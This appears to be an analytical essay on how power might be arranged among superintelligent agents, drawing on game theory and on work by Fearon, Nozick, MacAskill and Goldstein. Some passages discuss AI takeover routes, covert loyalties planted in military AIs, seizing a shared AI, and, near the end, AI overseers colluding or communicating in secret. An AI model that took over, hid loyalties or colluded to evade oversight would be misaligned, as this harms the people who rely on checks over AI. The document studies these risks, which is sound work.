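The argument about credible promises comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Suppose A receives 50 units every year and B and C receive 20 each. This year B and C could revolt with an 80% chance of success, but next year they will have no chance. A revolt would permanently destroy a third of everyone's income. B and C would then get 30 each a year if they won and nothing if they lost, so each can expect an average of 24 a year from revolting.

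A would do better to give B and C 5 units each every year, leaving A with 40 and the others with 25 each. But B and C know that A can stop giving them units once the danger has passed. They expect 25 this year and 20 in every later year, so they revolt. If A gives them votes instead, they can keep the transfers going, because they are the majority and A can't easily take the votes back.

B and C could also vote to take everything A has, and A would rather face the revolt than lose it all. So in this example voting keeps the peace only if a right also limits what the majority can take, which is a good argument for combining voting with such a right.

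It is unclear whether rulers in the far future would still fear a revolt. Goldstein and Salib note that better surveillance could make revolts easier to detect, while cheap and powerful weapons could make them more dangerous. If rulers used AIs to suppress revolts, those AIs might have goals of their own and demand a share. But in an interview with Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, Goldstein and Salib discussed how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler would no longer need human supporters.

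That possibility also weakens their historical evidence. They point out that Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation but predicted a crisis that liberal societies avoided, partly through the welfare state. But the governments of those societies needed millions of people to work and fight. Liberal institutions might respond less well to people who are no longer needed for either.

### The dispute over viatopia and the long reflection

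Goldstein and Salib criticise two liberal-sounding proposals that they fear could turn illiberal in practice. The first is viatopia, the open-ended goal that MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He compares it to high ground from which lost travellers can survey the terrain before they choose a route. A viatopian society might have material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war. It would also keep many futures open and make decisions in a way that lets better arguments win over time.

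MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib test this definition with two strategies. In the first, a small group of people with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. This has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum, and they count failure as worth nothing. The second strategy keeps markets and democracy and is certain to produce a society worth 45%. The first strategy is worth 10% on average, but only it could reach the threshold. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy viatopianism recommends.

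A viatopian can answer that the definition describes a target without requiring anyone to maximise the chance of reaching it. Ranking the strategies by expected value rules out the coup, but then the 50% threshold doesn't affect the decision. The coup also conflicts with MacAskill's informal description, because it closes off options and takes away most people's say. So the example is more of a problem for the formal definition than for the general idea.

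MacAskill argues that society needs a shared direction because the transition to superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people who solved them one by one would have no guide to which to put first. They might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Goldstein and Salib prefer institutions that improve things at the margin and need no end-state in mind. An election would let people choose between speeding up and slowing down, but voters would still need some idea of the future they want, and viatopia could supply one without replacing the election.

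The second proposal is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Society would make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate, perhaps for centuries, what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies grow, and that growth transforms them. At 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. To spend 200 years preparing for such a change, people would have to prevent it in the meantime, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development.

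This reading is fair, since Haydn Belfield, who defends longtermism in *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, writes that proponents want to delay both human enhancement and substantial space settlement until the reflection is over. But a temporary restriction isn't necessarily illiberal. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that longtermists should be liberals, and that this plausibly justifies some limits on people's freedom now to protect future people's freedom, as with climate change.

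MacAskill also suggests narrower restrictions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. A limit on claiming resources in space could start only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Growth on Earth could continue under this limit, but society could still lose a great deal, since the sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Major laws could expire after 20 years, or after a certain amount of computation, unless legislators renewed them.

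Goldstein and Salib consider two other versions of the long reflection. In one, people keep debating their values, as liberal societies have done for centuries. In the other, a superintelligent AI does the reflecting. It could finish in an hour, but people might reject its conclusions. Society could force everyone to obey them, much as an AI following Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition could override people's present decisions. Or the AI could argue for its conclusions in public like anyone else, which is the liberal option. Goldstein and Salib suspect that this would have little effect because the AI might not persuade anyone. It might also be so persuasive that the debate would not really be free.

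Charbel Raphael, replying to MacAskill, proposes a mixture in which small and medium-sized societies would try out their own visions of a good life, a common budget would pay for solving the most urgent problems, and viatopia would serve as a shared culture. He thinks the shared culture would be the hardest part, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design.

### An authority that enforces only peace and property

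The philosopher Robert Nozick developed the idea of many experimental societies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Bertrand Russell, and doubted that one kind of society could be best for all of them. He therefore proposed a framework in which anyone can try to found a community, and people can join or leave as they like. A community could run itself as a commune, a monastery or a market, and could impose strict rules on its members, but it couldn't force its way of life on outsiders.

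Nozick began with a thought experiment in which you imagine a world and its people, but they can also imagine other worlds and move there. If you imagine a world in which everyone serves you, the others will leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine a better one that would keep its own members. People in a lasting world don't have to accept less than they contribute, because another group would gain by offering them more.

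Real communities can only approximate this. Moving is expensive, members may not know what life is like elsewhere, and a community may try to stop them from leaving. Nozick's framework therefore needs a central authority to settle disputes between communities and enforce the right to leave. He identified the framework with a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He thought such a state could arise unplanned, as one protection agency came to dominate the others.

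The unobtrusive kind of machine singleton that Bostrom described could do this job. He warned against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. Some singletons would have these faults, but others might not. Under such an authority, people would settle almost everything by making deals, and would vote only in communities that chose to. The fixed rules would cover peace, property and the right to leave.

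The right to leave would change what a majority can do. In the original version of the common project, each agent holds 30 units, and A and B could vote to make C contribute alone, which would leave C with 12. If C can leave with its 30 units, A and B have to ensure it gets at least 30 by staying, because the project isn't worthwhile for only two agents. If C would lose 10 units by moving, it will accept anything above 20, and if it has to leave all its units behind, it will accept almost anything.

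Strong members can also use the right to leave. When A holds 50 units and B and C hold 20 each, majority rule can give everyone 36, but A would rather leave and keep its 50. B and C then have to go back to bargaining and offer A a deal to stay.

An authority this limited may also tolerate terrible things inside its communities. *The Technology of Liberalism* describes liberalism as giving each person a sphere that others can't violate, then letting whatever happens happen. A commenter objects that technology for defending these spheres can also protect bad things. For example, someone could torture simulated beings inside an encrypted computation. To stop this, the authority would have to inspect everyone's computations, and it would no longer be so limited.

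### A coalition that governs for a limited term

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a central authority might arise from the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first project to build AGI might use it to reach superintelligence before anyone else could catch up. It could then automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from settling space. Whoever governed the project would in effect govern the world. A private company is less likely to gain this power, because its government could take control of it first.

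If this scenario is realistic, Forethought thinks it strengthens the case for the following arrangement, though it doesn't claim that the arrangement is best overall:

- A coalition of democratic governments runs the project.
- Each member has a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries don't get disproportionate power.
- The arrangement is temporary, and the members renegotiate it after a set number of years.
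- Countries outside the coalition get major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

In this arrangement, votes control the AI, fixed rules set the shares and the term, and deals with outsiders give them less reason to attack the project or steal its technology.

Forethought would leave out authoritarian countries partly because the United States is unlikely to accept a global democracy. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding a single ruler. Going from one ruler to 100 million people with a say multiplies the number of people involved by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. The number of people is a crude measure of diversity, since 400 million people from similar countries may agree on a lot. The argument also doesn't address why billions of people should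 have no vote in what might become their government.

Fixed voting shares stop countries from gaining power by growing their populations. Suppose country X has 60 million people and 60 votes, while country Y has 40 million people and 40 votes. If votes followed population, Y could take control by creating 21 million digital citizens. With fixed shares it couldn't, but if Y's population later grew to 600 million, each person in X would have 15 times as much voting power as each person in Y. Forethought acknowledges this tension but doesn't resolve it.

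The temporary term has a precedent in Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. As MacAskill describes it, the countries started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project.

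A temporary term protects weaker members only if they have a good bargaining position when it ends. Suppose A has arranged for B and C to contribute all their units to the common project while A contributes nothing, which leaves A with 54 units and B and C with 24 each. B and C want equal contributions, which would give everyone 36. If the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones, A can refuse forever. If the project stops when the term ends, each agent goes back to 30 and A does better to accept 36, but someone still has to make A stop the project at that point.

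### Holding the authority to its limits

Suppose the three agents hire a guard to make sure everyone contributes. A guard strong enough to take 30 units from any of them may also be able to take all 90 and keep them. All these combined arrangements face some version of this problem, because whatever can enforce limits on everyone else may be able to ignore the limits on itself.

According to *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of Daryl Levinson's *Law for Leviathan* (2024), the strictest version of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view treats the state as the only source of law, so the state cannot itself be subject to law. A weak authority also has risks. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, warn that AGI could produce a despotic state through surveillance, or an absent one that loses its legitimacy to powerful private groups.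 They propose technical safeguards, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and adaptable regulation.

One traditional answer is to divide the authority's powers. MacAskill suggests buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it. Suppose a coup needs the help of three agencies, and each has a 10% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three help is 0.1%. That chance could be as high as 10% if the agencies all run copies of one AI model.

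Even independent agencies could agree to seize the 90 units and split them, and superintelligent agents would be good at making such deals. So dividing powers works only if the agencies want different things or would lose by colluding, and if each can resist the others. The comment on *The Technology of Liberalism* suggests that democracy arose because it was easy to teach a peasant to kill a knight with a gun, and raises the concern that AI weapons will favour whoever is already strongest. Goldstein and Salib expect elections and separated powers to keep any one institution from dominating, but these safeguards would do so only if they also divided control over AI soldiers and officials.

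The designers could also build the limits into the enforcer by training military AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. A ruler who ordered one would then have nobody to carry it out. This assumes that the training works and that nobody can secretly retrain or replace the AIs. MacAskill cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. He recommends thorough testing and security strict enough to limit even senior executives' access.

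Built-in limits also need someone to interpret them. A rule to protect property, for example, doesn't settle whether a laundry has a right to clean air or the factory next door has a right to emit smoke. If the enforcer decides, it is making policy. If the members can amend the rules, whoever controls the amendments gains some control over the enforcer, but if nobody can amend them, any mistake stays, as it would with a fixed-objective optimiser. There should be fewer mistakes in a short list of prohibitions, though, than in a complete account of what is good.

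A right to leave avoids some of these problems because people can use it without winning a vote or a court case. But it assumes that they have somewhere to go and can take what they need. In Nozick's framework, people who leave a bad community remain under the same central authority, so the right to leave puts pressure on communities but hardly any on the authority above them. To escape the authority, people would have to move beyond its reach, for example to a distant star, where it also couldn't stop them from building weapons.

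## Which arrangements last

Agents that have moved beyond the reach of any authority can protect themselves only with deals and weapons. Their deals, including those between agents of roughly equal strength, last as long as no agent expects to do better by fighting.

### Why agents might fight when a deal is available

War destroys some of what both sides want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, because of this loss, there is under very broad conditions a peaceful division that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B dispute a resource worth 1, each would win a war half of the time, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect 0.4 from a war, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. The lack of a central authority can't explain a war by itself, because it doesn't explain why A and B would fail to agree on one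 of these divisions.

One explanation is that each side has reason to hide things it knows about itself. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would do 0.1 or 0.4 of damage to B, and thinks both equally likely. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war. If A demands 0.6, B accepts in either case, because the remaining 0.4 is at least as much as it could expect from fighting. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if the damage would be 0.4. A then gets 0.9 half of the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.65. This is more than 0.6, so A demands 0.9 despite the risk of war. B can't prevent this by saying that war would do it little damage, since it would say so even if the damage would be large.

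Hard evidence of an agent's strength might convince a rival, but revealing it can be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russia underestimated the Japanese military. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct this, because Russia had no reason to believe announcements, and a detailed explanation might have spoiled Japan's plan for winning. Superintelligent agents might find ways to prove their strength without revealing such details. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a similar method for nuclear warheads, which would let an inspector confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

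In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's account to AIs and humans and thinks information problems are especially likely between them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, a war between AIs and humans would have no precedent, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Superintelligent agents with very different designs could have similar problems with each other.

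Two claimants to a prize that seems impossible to divide, such as a throne, could draw lots for it, as long as the loser kept its word. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems.

### Promises that a rising power won't keep

Fearon's other main explanation is that a deal can fail even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. Suppose the resource is worth 1 in each of 11 periods, and the winner of a war keeps it from then on. A war still costs each side 0.1. B has a 50% chance of winning now, but A is about to make a technical breakthrough that will cut B's chance to 10% from the second period on.

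If B attacks now, it can expect

$$0.5 \times 11 - 0.1 = 5.4.$$

If it waits, A can give it at most the whole resource in the first period. After that, A has to offer only what B could expect from a war it would probably lose, so waiting is worth at most

$$1 + (0.1 \times 10 - 0.1) = 1.9.$$

B therefore attacks, even though both sides would prefer to share the resource equally for all 11 periods, which would give each of them 5.5 instead of 5.4. A would promise this today, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise after the breakthrough. As Fearon points out, a declining power in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival.

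Coase's argument suggests that B could sell its power to attack, much as a factory can sell its right to emit smoke. The general claim, which economists call the political Coase theorem, is that bargaining should lead a society to efficient policies and institutions whoever holds power. In 2003 Acemoglu argued that the theorem fails because no court can make the powerful keep a contract about how they will use their power later.

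The speed of a shift in power matters a great deal. In the example, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall below 45% in a single step. But if the chance falls by only 5 percentage points per period, until it reaches 10%, A can keep the peace by giving B the whole resource in the first period, 0.9 in the second, 0.8 in the third and so on. B doesn't have to trust A to keep sharing the resource, because at each step B is still strong enough to make A regret stopping. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities partly because sudden shifts in power make credible bargains harder. Agents that bargain without a central authority would have to agree on such a cap themselves and check that nobody exceeds it.

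A could also share its new strength. Fearon describes how, in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, which weakened the motive for preventive war. As a software agent, A could give B the breakthrough itself. Or A could hand the resource to a program that both have read and that would divide it equally between them, but the program would have to withstand A once A reached its full strength.

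### Striking first and committing first

Large advantages to striking first can also rule out peace. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time. With a resource worth 1 and war costs of 0.1, a surprise attack is worth 0.7 to either side. Each would need a share of at least 0.7 to leave the other alone, and they can't both have that. In general, no stable division exists if

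$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B,$$

where $p_f$ is A's chance of winning if it attacks first, $p_s$ is its chance if B does, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of war. Future dealings don't help if a successful attack eliminates the victim, who can't then refuse to deal with the attacker.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed these advantages were very large, they didn't reason that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of acceptable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. Between software agents, they could be enough to cause a war if an attack took seconds and left the victim unable to respond.

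The power to make binding promises should help agents trade, but it can also cause conflict. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described "commitment races", in which each agent rushes to bind itself to a demand before the other does. Suppose A and B are dividing a territory worth 10. Each can bind itself to fight unless it gets 7, or it can stay flexible. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

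| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A binds itself** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

If B is already bound, A does better to accept 3 than to fight for 2. So each agent wants to commit first and let the other know. If neither can see what the other is doing, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy is for each to bind itself with a probability of two thirds, and they then fight 44% of the time. Kokotajlo worries that the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to.

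Yudkowsky suggested a partial remedy in 2013. A can refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If A refuses a demand for 7 with a probability of 41%, B can expect only 4.95 from making it, less than the 5 it gets from a fair split. This policy works only if B learns of it before committing itself. It also causes some deals to fail when the two honestly disagree about fairness. If B believes that it deserves 6, A has to refuse a little over a quarter of the time to make that demand unprofitable.

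### When anarchy holds together

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied contestants who can seize and defend resources with no authority over them. Hirshleifer's examples range from international struggles over resources to male elephant seals fighting over females. In his model, each contestant divides the resources it holds between production and fighting. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the amounts that A and B spend on fighting, the resources they come to control are in the ratio

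$$\frac{R_A}{R_B} = \left(\frac{F_A}{F_B}\right)^m.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive fighting is. Suppose A starts with 10% more resources than B and both spend the same proportion on fighting. If $m$ is 0.5, A's lead shrinks to about 5% in the next round and keeps shrinking. If $m$ is 2, the lead grows to 21%, then 46%, and after five rounds A holds 21 times as much as B.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, finds that anarchy lasts only if the decisiveness of conflict, $m$, is low enough (below 1 in this model) and each contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. The second condition can fail even while $m$ is below 1. In equilibrium, two equally matched contestants each spend a fraction $m/(2-m)$ of their resources on fighting. If A and B hold 45 units each and $m$ is 0.5, each spends 15 on fighting and has 30 left for production. If $m$ is 0.9,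 each has only about 8 left. If they need 10 to keep running, anarchy breaks down even though neither is winning.

Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, lets each member of a side choose how much to fight, and finds that anarchy can then be stable even when $m$ is well above 1. This is more encouraging for groups of humans, who often leave the fighting to others, than for an agent made up of a million copies with one aim, because none of the copies has a reason to hold back.

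With three or more agents, the weaker ones can also combine. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) modelled states with no outside enforcer and found that competition alone can produce stability. If A, B and C hold 30 units each, A and B could destroy C and split its units, leaving them with 45 each. But if B then gained even a small lead, nobody would be left to help A. So A has a selfish reason to keep C alive.

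Peace can be fragile if a few agents want to dominate. *War or peace?* models individuals who don't know one another's intentions and adjust their behaviour as they learn from repeated encounters. In this model, even a small percentage of dominators can gradually drive everyone into war, because peaceful individuals learn to imitate them. Superintelligent agents might avoid this if they can tell an agent that wants to dominate from one that fights out of fear.

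### How a dominant power could form

Bargaining could also end without a war if the agents built an institution to protect their property and it grew into a government. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) explains why they would need to build one. In its model, players can spend resources on guns, which help them both keep their own goods and steal, or on a shared system of security, which makes stealing harder for everyone. Because contributing to security reduces what a player can steal, nobody contributes if all decisions are made at once. Players may contribute if they can commit their contributions before deciding how much to fight, but this becomes harder as the population grows.

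The California gold rush shows how mutual policing can fail as a group grows. By the end of 1848, between 5,000 and 10,000 miners had arrived. They set the size of claims at meetings, usually by majority vote, and helped one another drive off claim jumpers. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, more miners left the policing to others, and the system collapsed. In Boyce and Bruner's model, a king can stop the conflict by taxing everyone to pay for security, but may then take the gains for himself.

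Nozick described how a ruler could emerge without anyone choosing one. People without a government would hire agencies to protect them, and clients of different agencies would sometimes accuse each other. If two agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients have a reason to switch, because the protection they bought doesn't work against the winner's clients. If each wins near its own base, they end up with separate territories. If they are evenly matched and want to stop fighting, they agree to obey the same judge. Each outcome leaves one system of enforcement in each area.

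The last route is the most likely one for agents that are good at making deals, and economists disagree about where it leads. Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that if agencies can cooperate well enough to settle their disputes, they can also cooperate to shut out competitors and so effectively become a government. David Friedman replied that agencies need only separate agreements with each other, so there is no central network to exclude a newcomer from. Friedman's reply works best if a newcomer can defend itself while it looks for partners.

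Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI could eliminate its rivals before they can protect themselves, which they call part of the "polarity problem". In their simplest model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can and the second prepares a defence. The first ends up alone if

$$T_{\text{attack}} < T_{\text{lag}} + T_{\text{defence}},$$

where the three terms are the time it takes to prepare an attack, the second AI's delay behind the first, and the time it takes to prepare a defence. How long an AI takes to become powerful makes no difference as long as it is the same for both.

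For example, if an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3, and the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, it is defeated before it begins preparing. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in each number, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single power emerging at about 0.3% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

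Among equals, no agent has much of a lead, but any important invention could give one of them a new lead. Over a very long time, this favours rule by a single power. If each century brings a 1% chance that someone gains a decisive lead, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 centuries is 63%. Once a single power forms, it can prevent most challenges to its rule, so the world is less likely to change back. This argument depends on the danger not fading. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every century, the total chance stays below 2% however long the agents wait.

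### Why several powers might last anyway

The best reason to expect the danger to fade is that defence may become easy. An attacker has to eliminate its victim or leave it too weak to retaliate, and a software agent can hide copies of itself. If an agent hides 100 copies and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of finding them all, assuming the searches are independent. But a flaw shared by all the copies could let an attacker destroy them together, and a surviving copy with no machines or energy can't retaliate.

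Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers in computer security have the advantage when both sides spend little, because they need only one flaw that the defender has missed. With enough spending, the defender can find and fix most of the flaws. Superintelligent agents could probably do a great deal of checking, although new software keeps introducing new flaws.

In the same draft, an agent that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack, since a hidden leader might strike first. Additional rivals also favour defence, because an attacker that wants to rule alone has to defeat all of them, and any of them might attack it. Agents that value peace can agree on a fair division more easily if they are open about their capabilities, but the leader can also learn from this openness that it is safe to attack.

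Verifiable promises can solve several of these problems at once. Programs that can read each other's code can enforce a promise without a court, and a rising power could use such a program to guarantee payments to a declining one. Verifiable promises could also make commitment races less dangerous, if each agent bound itself to a fair division on the condition that the other did the same. But these promises depend on defence, because an agent that can seize the machine running a program can ignore the promise. Bargaining among equals could last a very long time if defence takes few resources and power shifts slowly, but it probably won't last if defence takes many resources and power shifts quickly.

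### Taking over a shared AI

Under collective control, members have already put much of their power into one system, so a faction needs to capture only that system. In the original version of the common project, each of the three members ends up with 36 units when they all contribute everything. Suppose A could seize the AI and take all 90 units. If a failed attempt would leave A with nothing, A gains by trying when its chance of success is above 40%. If the worst penalty is expulsion with its original 30 units, the chance needs to be above only 10%. Severe penalties therefore make seizure much less attractive, but the members may rely on the same AI that A is trying to seize to impose them.

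Members may also have a reason to act before they lose a majority. Suppose A and B usually vote together, and C is about to create two copies of itself that will each have a vote. C's bloc would then permanently hold three of the five votes. Like a declining power, A and B may prefer to suspend voting now, while they still have the majority. Collective control is therefore more stable when majorities change often and when there are limits on what a majority can take from the losers.

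Human history gives some reason for hope. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, though Thailand has since been an exception. One explanation is that in a rich country, people who lose an election still have a lot, which they would risk by fighting. A society of superintelligent agents would presumably be very rich. However, human coups usually require many people to obey illegal orders, and a faction that controlled the AI might need nobody else's help.

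This arrangement also has to survive threats from outside. If a rival bloc has an equally capable AI, the two blocs face each other as A and B did. Voting within one bloc can make its promises to the other harder to keep, because a later majority may not want a treaty that an earlier one approved. Members can make treaties harder to repeal, but then they give up some control over the AI.

### Drift and distance under one optimiser

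A fixed-objective optimiser is most vulnerable before it starts. Once it is running, agents left out of its objective permanently lose any chance of winning. In the example with 11 periods, B's chance would fall from 50% to zero, so waiting would be worth at most 1, compared with 5.4 for attacking. An optimiser that serves only its builders therefore gives everyone else a strong motive to stop it by force. Agents who merge voluntarily avoid this problem among themselves, but they still have to deal with anyone outside the merger.

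Once it is running, the optimiser has no rival factions as long as all its parts keep the same objective, but it will have to copy and redesign itself many times. If each redesign has a 0.01% chance of changing the objective, the original objective has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 redesigns. Software can guard against random damage much better than this. If three copies compare their records and correct any one that differs, an error gets through only when two are damaged at the same time. With a 0.01% chance of damage to each copy, that happens about three times in 100 million checks.

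Comparing copies doesn't catch a mistake that all of them make. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described one way this could happen, which he called an ontological crisis. An agent's objective refers to things in its model of the world, and the agent may later find a better model that doesn't include them. An optimiser told to protect "persons", for example, might need to decide what counts as a person among minds that constantly divide and recombine. All its copies could agree on an answer that its builders would have rejected.

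An optimiser that redesigns itself would also like to prove that its successor will pursue the same objective and reason correctly about it. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem makes this hard. A consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that relies only on such proofs can't fully trust a successor that uses the same system. It can trust one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would have a weaker system than the last. An optimiser could accept strong evidence instead of proof, but each redesign would then carry some risk.

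A single optimiser also makes some mistakes more dangerous. If three independent powers each have a 1% chance of destroying themselves with a bad technology, the chance that all three do so is one in a million. If one optimiser governs everyone and has the same chance of error, the chance that everyone is destroyed is 1%. But some mistakes, such as releasing an uncontrollable pathogen, might destroy everyone no matter who makes them. If each of the three powers has a 1% chance of making such a mistake, the total risk is about 3%, and an optimiser that could prevent dangerous experiments everywhere would be safer.

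Distance limits a single optimiser's control, as it does any ruler's. If the optimiser sends a copy to a star 1,000 light years away, news of a problem there takes at least 1,000 years to reach the centre, and any response takes at least as long to arrive. A perfect copy would not be tempted to declare independence, as a human governor might be, because it would already want what the centre wants. But if the copy's objective changed, the centre's lag in the polarity model would be at least 1,000 years, and an attack travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the news. The centre could keep strong defences ready, or give its colonies too little power to threaten it, although that would slow their work.

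### Evidence from present AI agents

Experiments with language models offer some early evidence about cooperation without a ruler. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), groups of agents shared a resource, such as a lake full of fish, that grew back if they left enough. The agents talked to each other and decided how much to take each month. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best one sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was important to the groups that succeeded. Agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

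The agents in that study often failed to work out the long-term effects of their choices. Later models are much more capable, but better reasoning doesn't automatically make agents cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game much like the common project, in which they could also pay to punish or reward each other. Some older models kept cooperation high, while models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o1 series, did notably worse. An agent that thinks more carefully about its own payoff in a game like this may notice sooner that it can let the others contribute.

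Results also vary between models and between repeated runs. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents repeatedly decide how much to give to one another, and new generations learned from the most successful strategies. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative than groups running GPT-4o, and did better still when they could give up some of their own resources to punish others. These experiments involve small stakes and rules that the agents cannot break, so they are weak evidence about agents that could seize a shared resource.

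Cooperation between agents can weaken arrangements that rely on separate agents to check each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of AI agents that ended their own runs to obtain information for others. If overseers behaved like this, they might help one another break the rules even when this harmed the helper.

Dividing authority among 1,000 agents does not guarantee 1,000 independent safeguards, since agents that can communicate may act as one group. To reduce this risk, a society could choose overseers with conflicting aims, reward them for reporting each other, and regularly test whether they can communicate in secret.

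## How well each arrangement uses resources

An arrangement can last a very long time and still waste much of its members' resources. Under bargaining, this waste is most likely with public goods, because agents who contribute nothing still benefit from them.

### Why agents stay out of a deal

In the original version of the common project, where each agent holds 30 units, only a deal that includes all three is worth making. That deal gives each agent 36 units, but if A and B pooled their units without C, they would end up with 24 each.

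A would do even better if only B and C pooled their units. It would keep its own 30 and get 24 from the project, for a total of 54. But if A openly refused to join, B and C would keep their units too. A would have to promise its units and then hold them back, which an escrow can prevent.

An escrow is less useful when the group is larger than the deal requires. Suppose D arrives with another 30 units and values the project as the others do. If all four contribute everything, each gets 48. If D refuses, A, B and C are still better off going ahead, because they get 36 each instead of 30. D then gets 66. Each of the four would prefer to be the one who stays out, so they may all wait for the others and end up with 30 each. A, B and C could threaten to cancel the project unless D joins, but they would each lose 6 by carrying out the threat.

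Under collective control, a vote can make all four agents contribute. An optimiser that gives them equal weight would put all 120 units into the project without seeking their agreement. Both arrangements have an advantage over bargaining for public goods, and this advantage tends to grow with the number of agents.

However, a majority can also waste resources, because votes show how many members gain from a plan but not how much they gain. Suppose A, B and C vote on a different project, which gives A and B 0.45 each per unit and gives C nothing. A unit produces only 0.9 in total, less than the 1 it is worth if its owner keeps it. But if all three have to contribute everything, A and B get 40.5 each, so they vote for the project. C ends up with nothing, and the combined total falls from 90 to 81. An optimiser with equal weights would reject this project, and so would A and B if they had to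 leave C with at least 30.

### Goods that people value for moral reasons

The common project benefits the agents themselves. People also want some goods for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that the ability to fund such goods together could greatly affect how good the future is, partly because people may one day control distant galaxies they will never visit.

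Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", a placeholder for something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, so without a deal they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch to consensium, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

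A second version of the model includes ordinary needs. Ten billion people share 100 trillion dollars, and every good costs one dollar per unit. Person $i$ spends $x_i$ on basic goods and $y_i$ on simulations, and $g$ is everyone's total spending on consensium. Each person's utility is

$$u_i = \sqrt{x_i} + 0.025\,y_i + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g.$$

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
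|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Everything else | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

A person who spends a dollar on their own simulations gains 0.025 units of utility. If all ten billion people each spend a dollar on consensium, each gains 0.05. Acting together therefore raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. This works only if at least five billion people take part, because with fewer, each person gains more by spending on their own simulations.

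Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be widely spread, under a government that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent societies, where nobody could make the others contribute.

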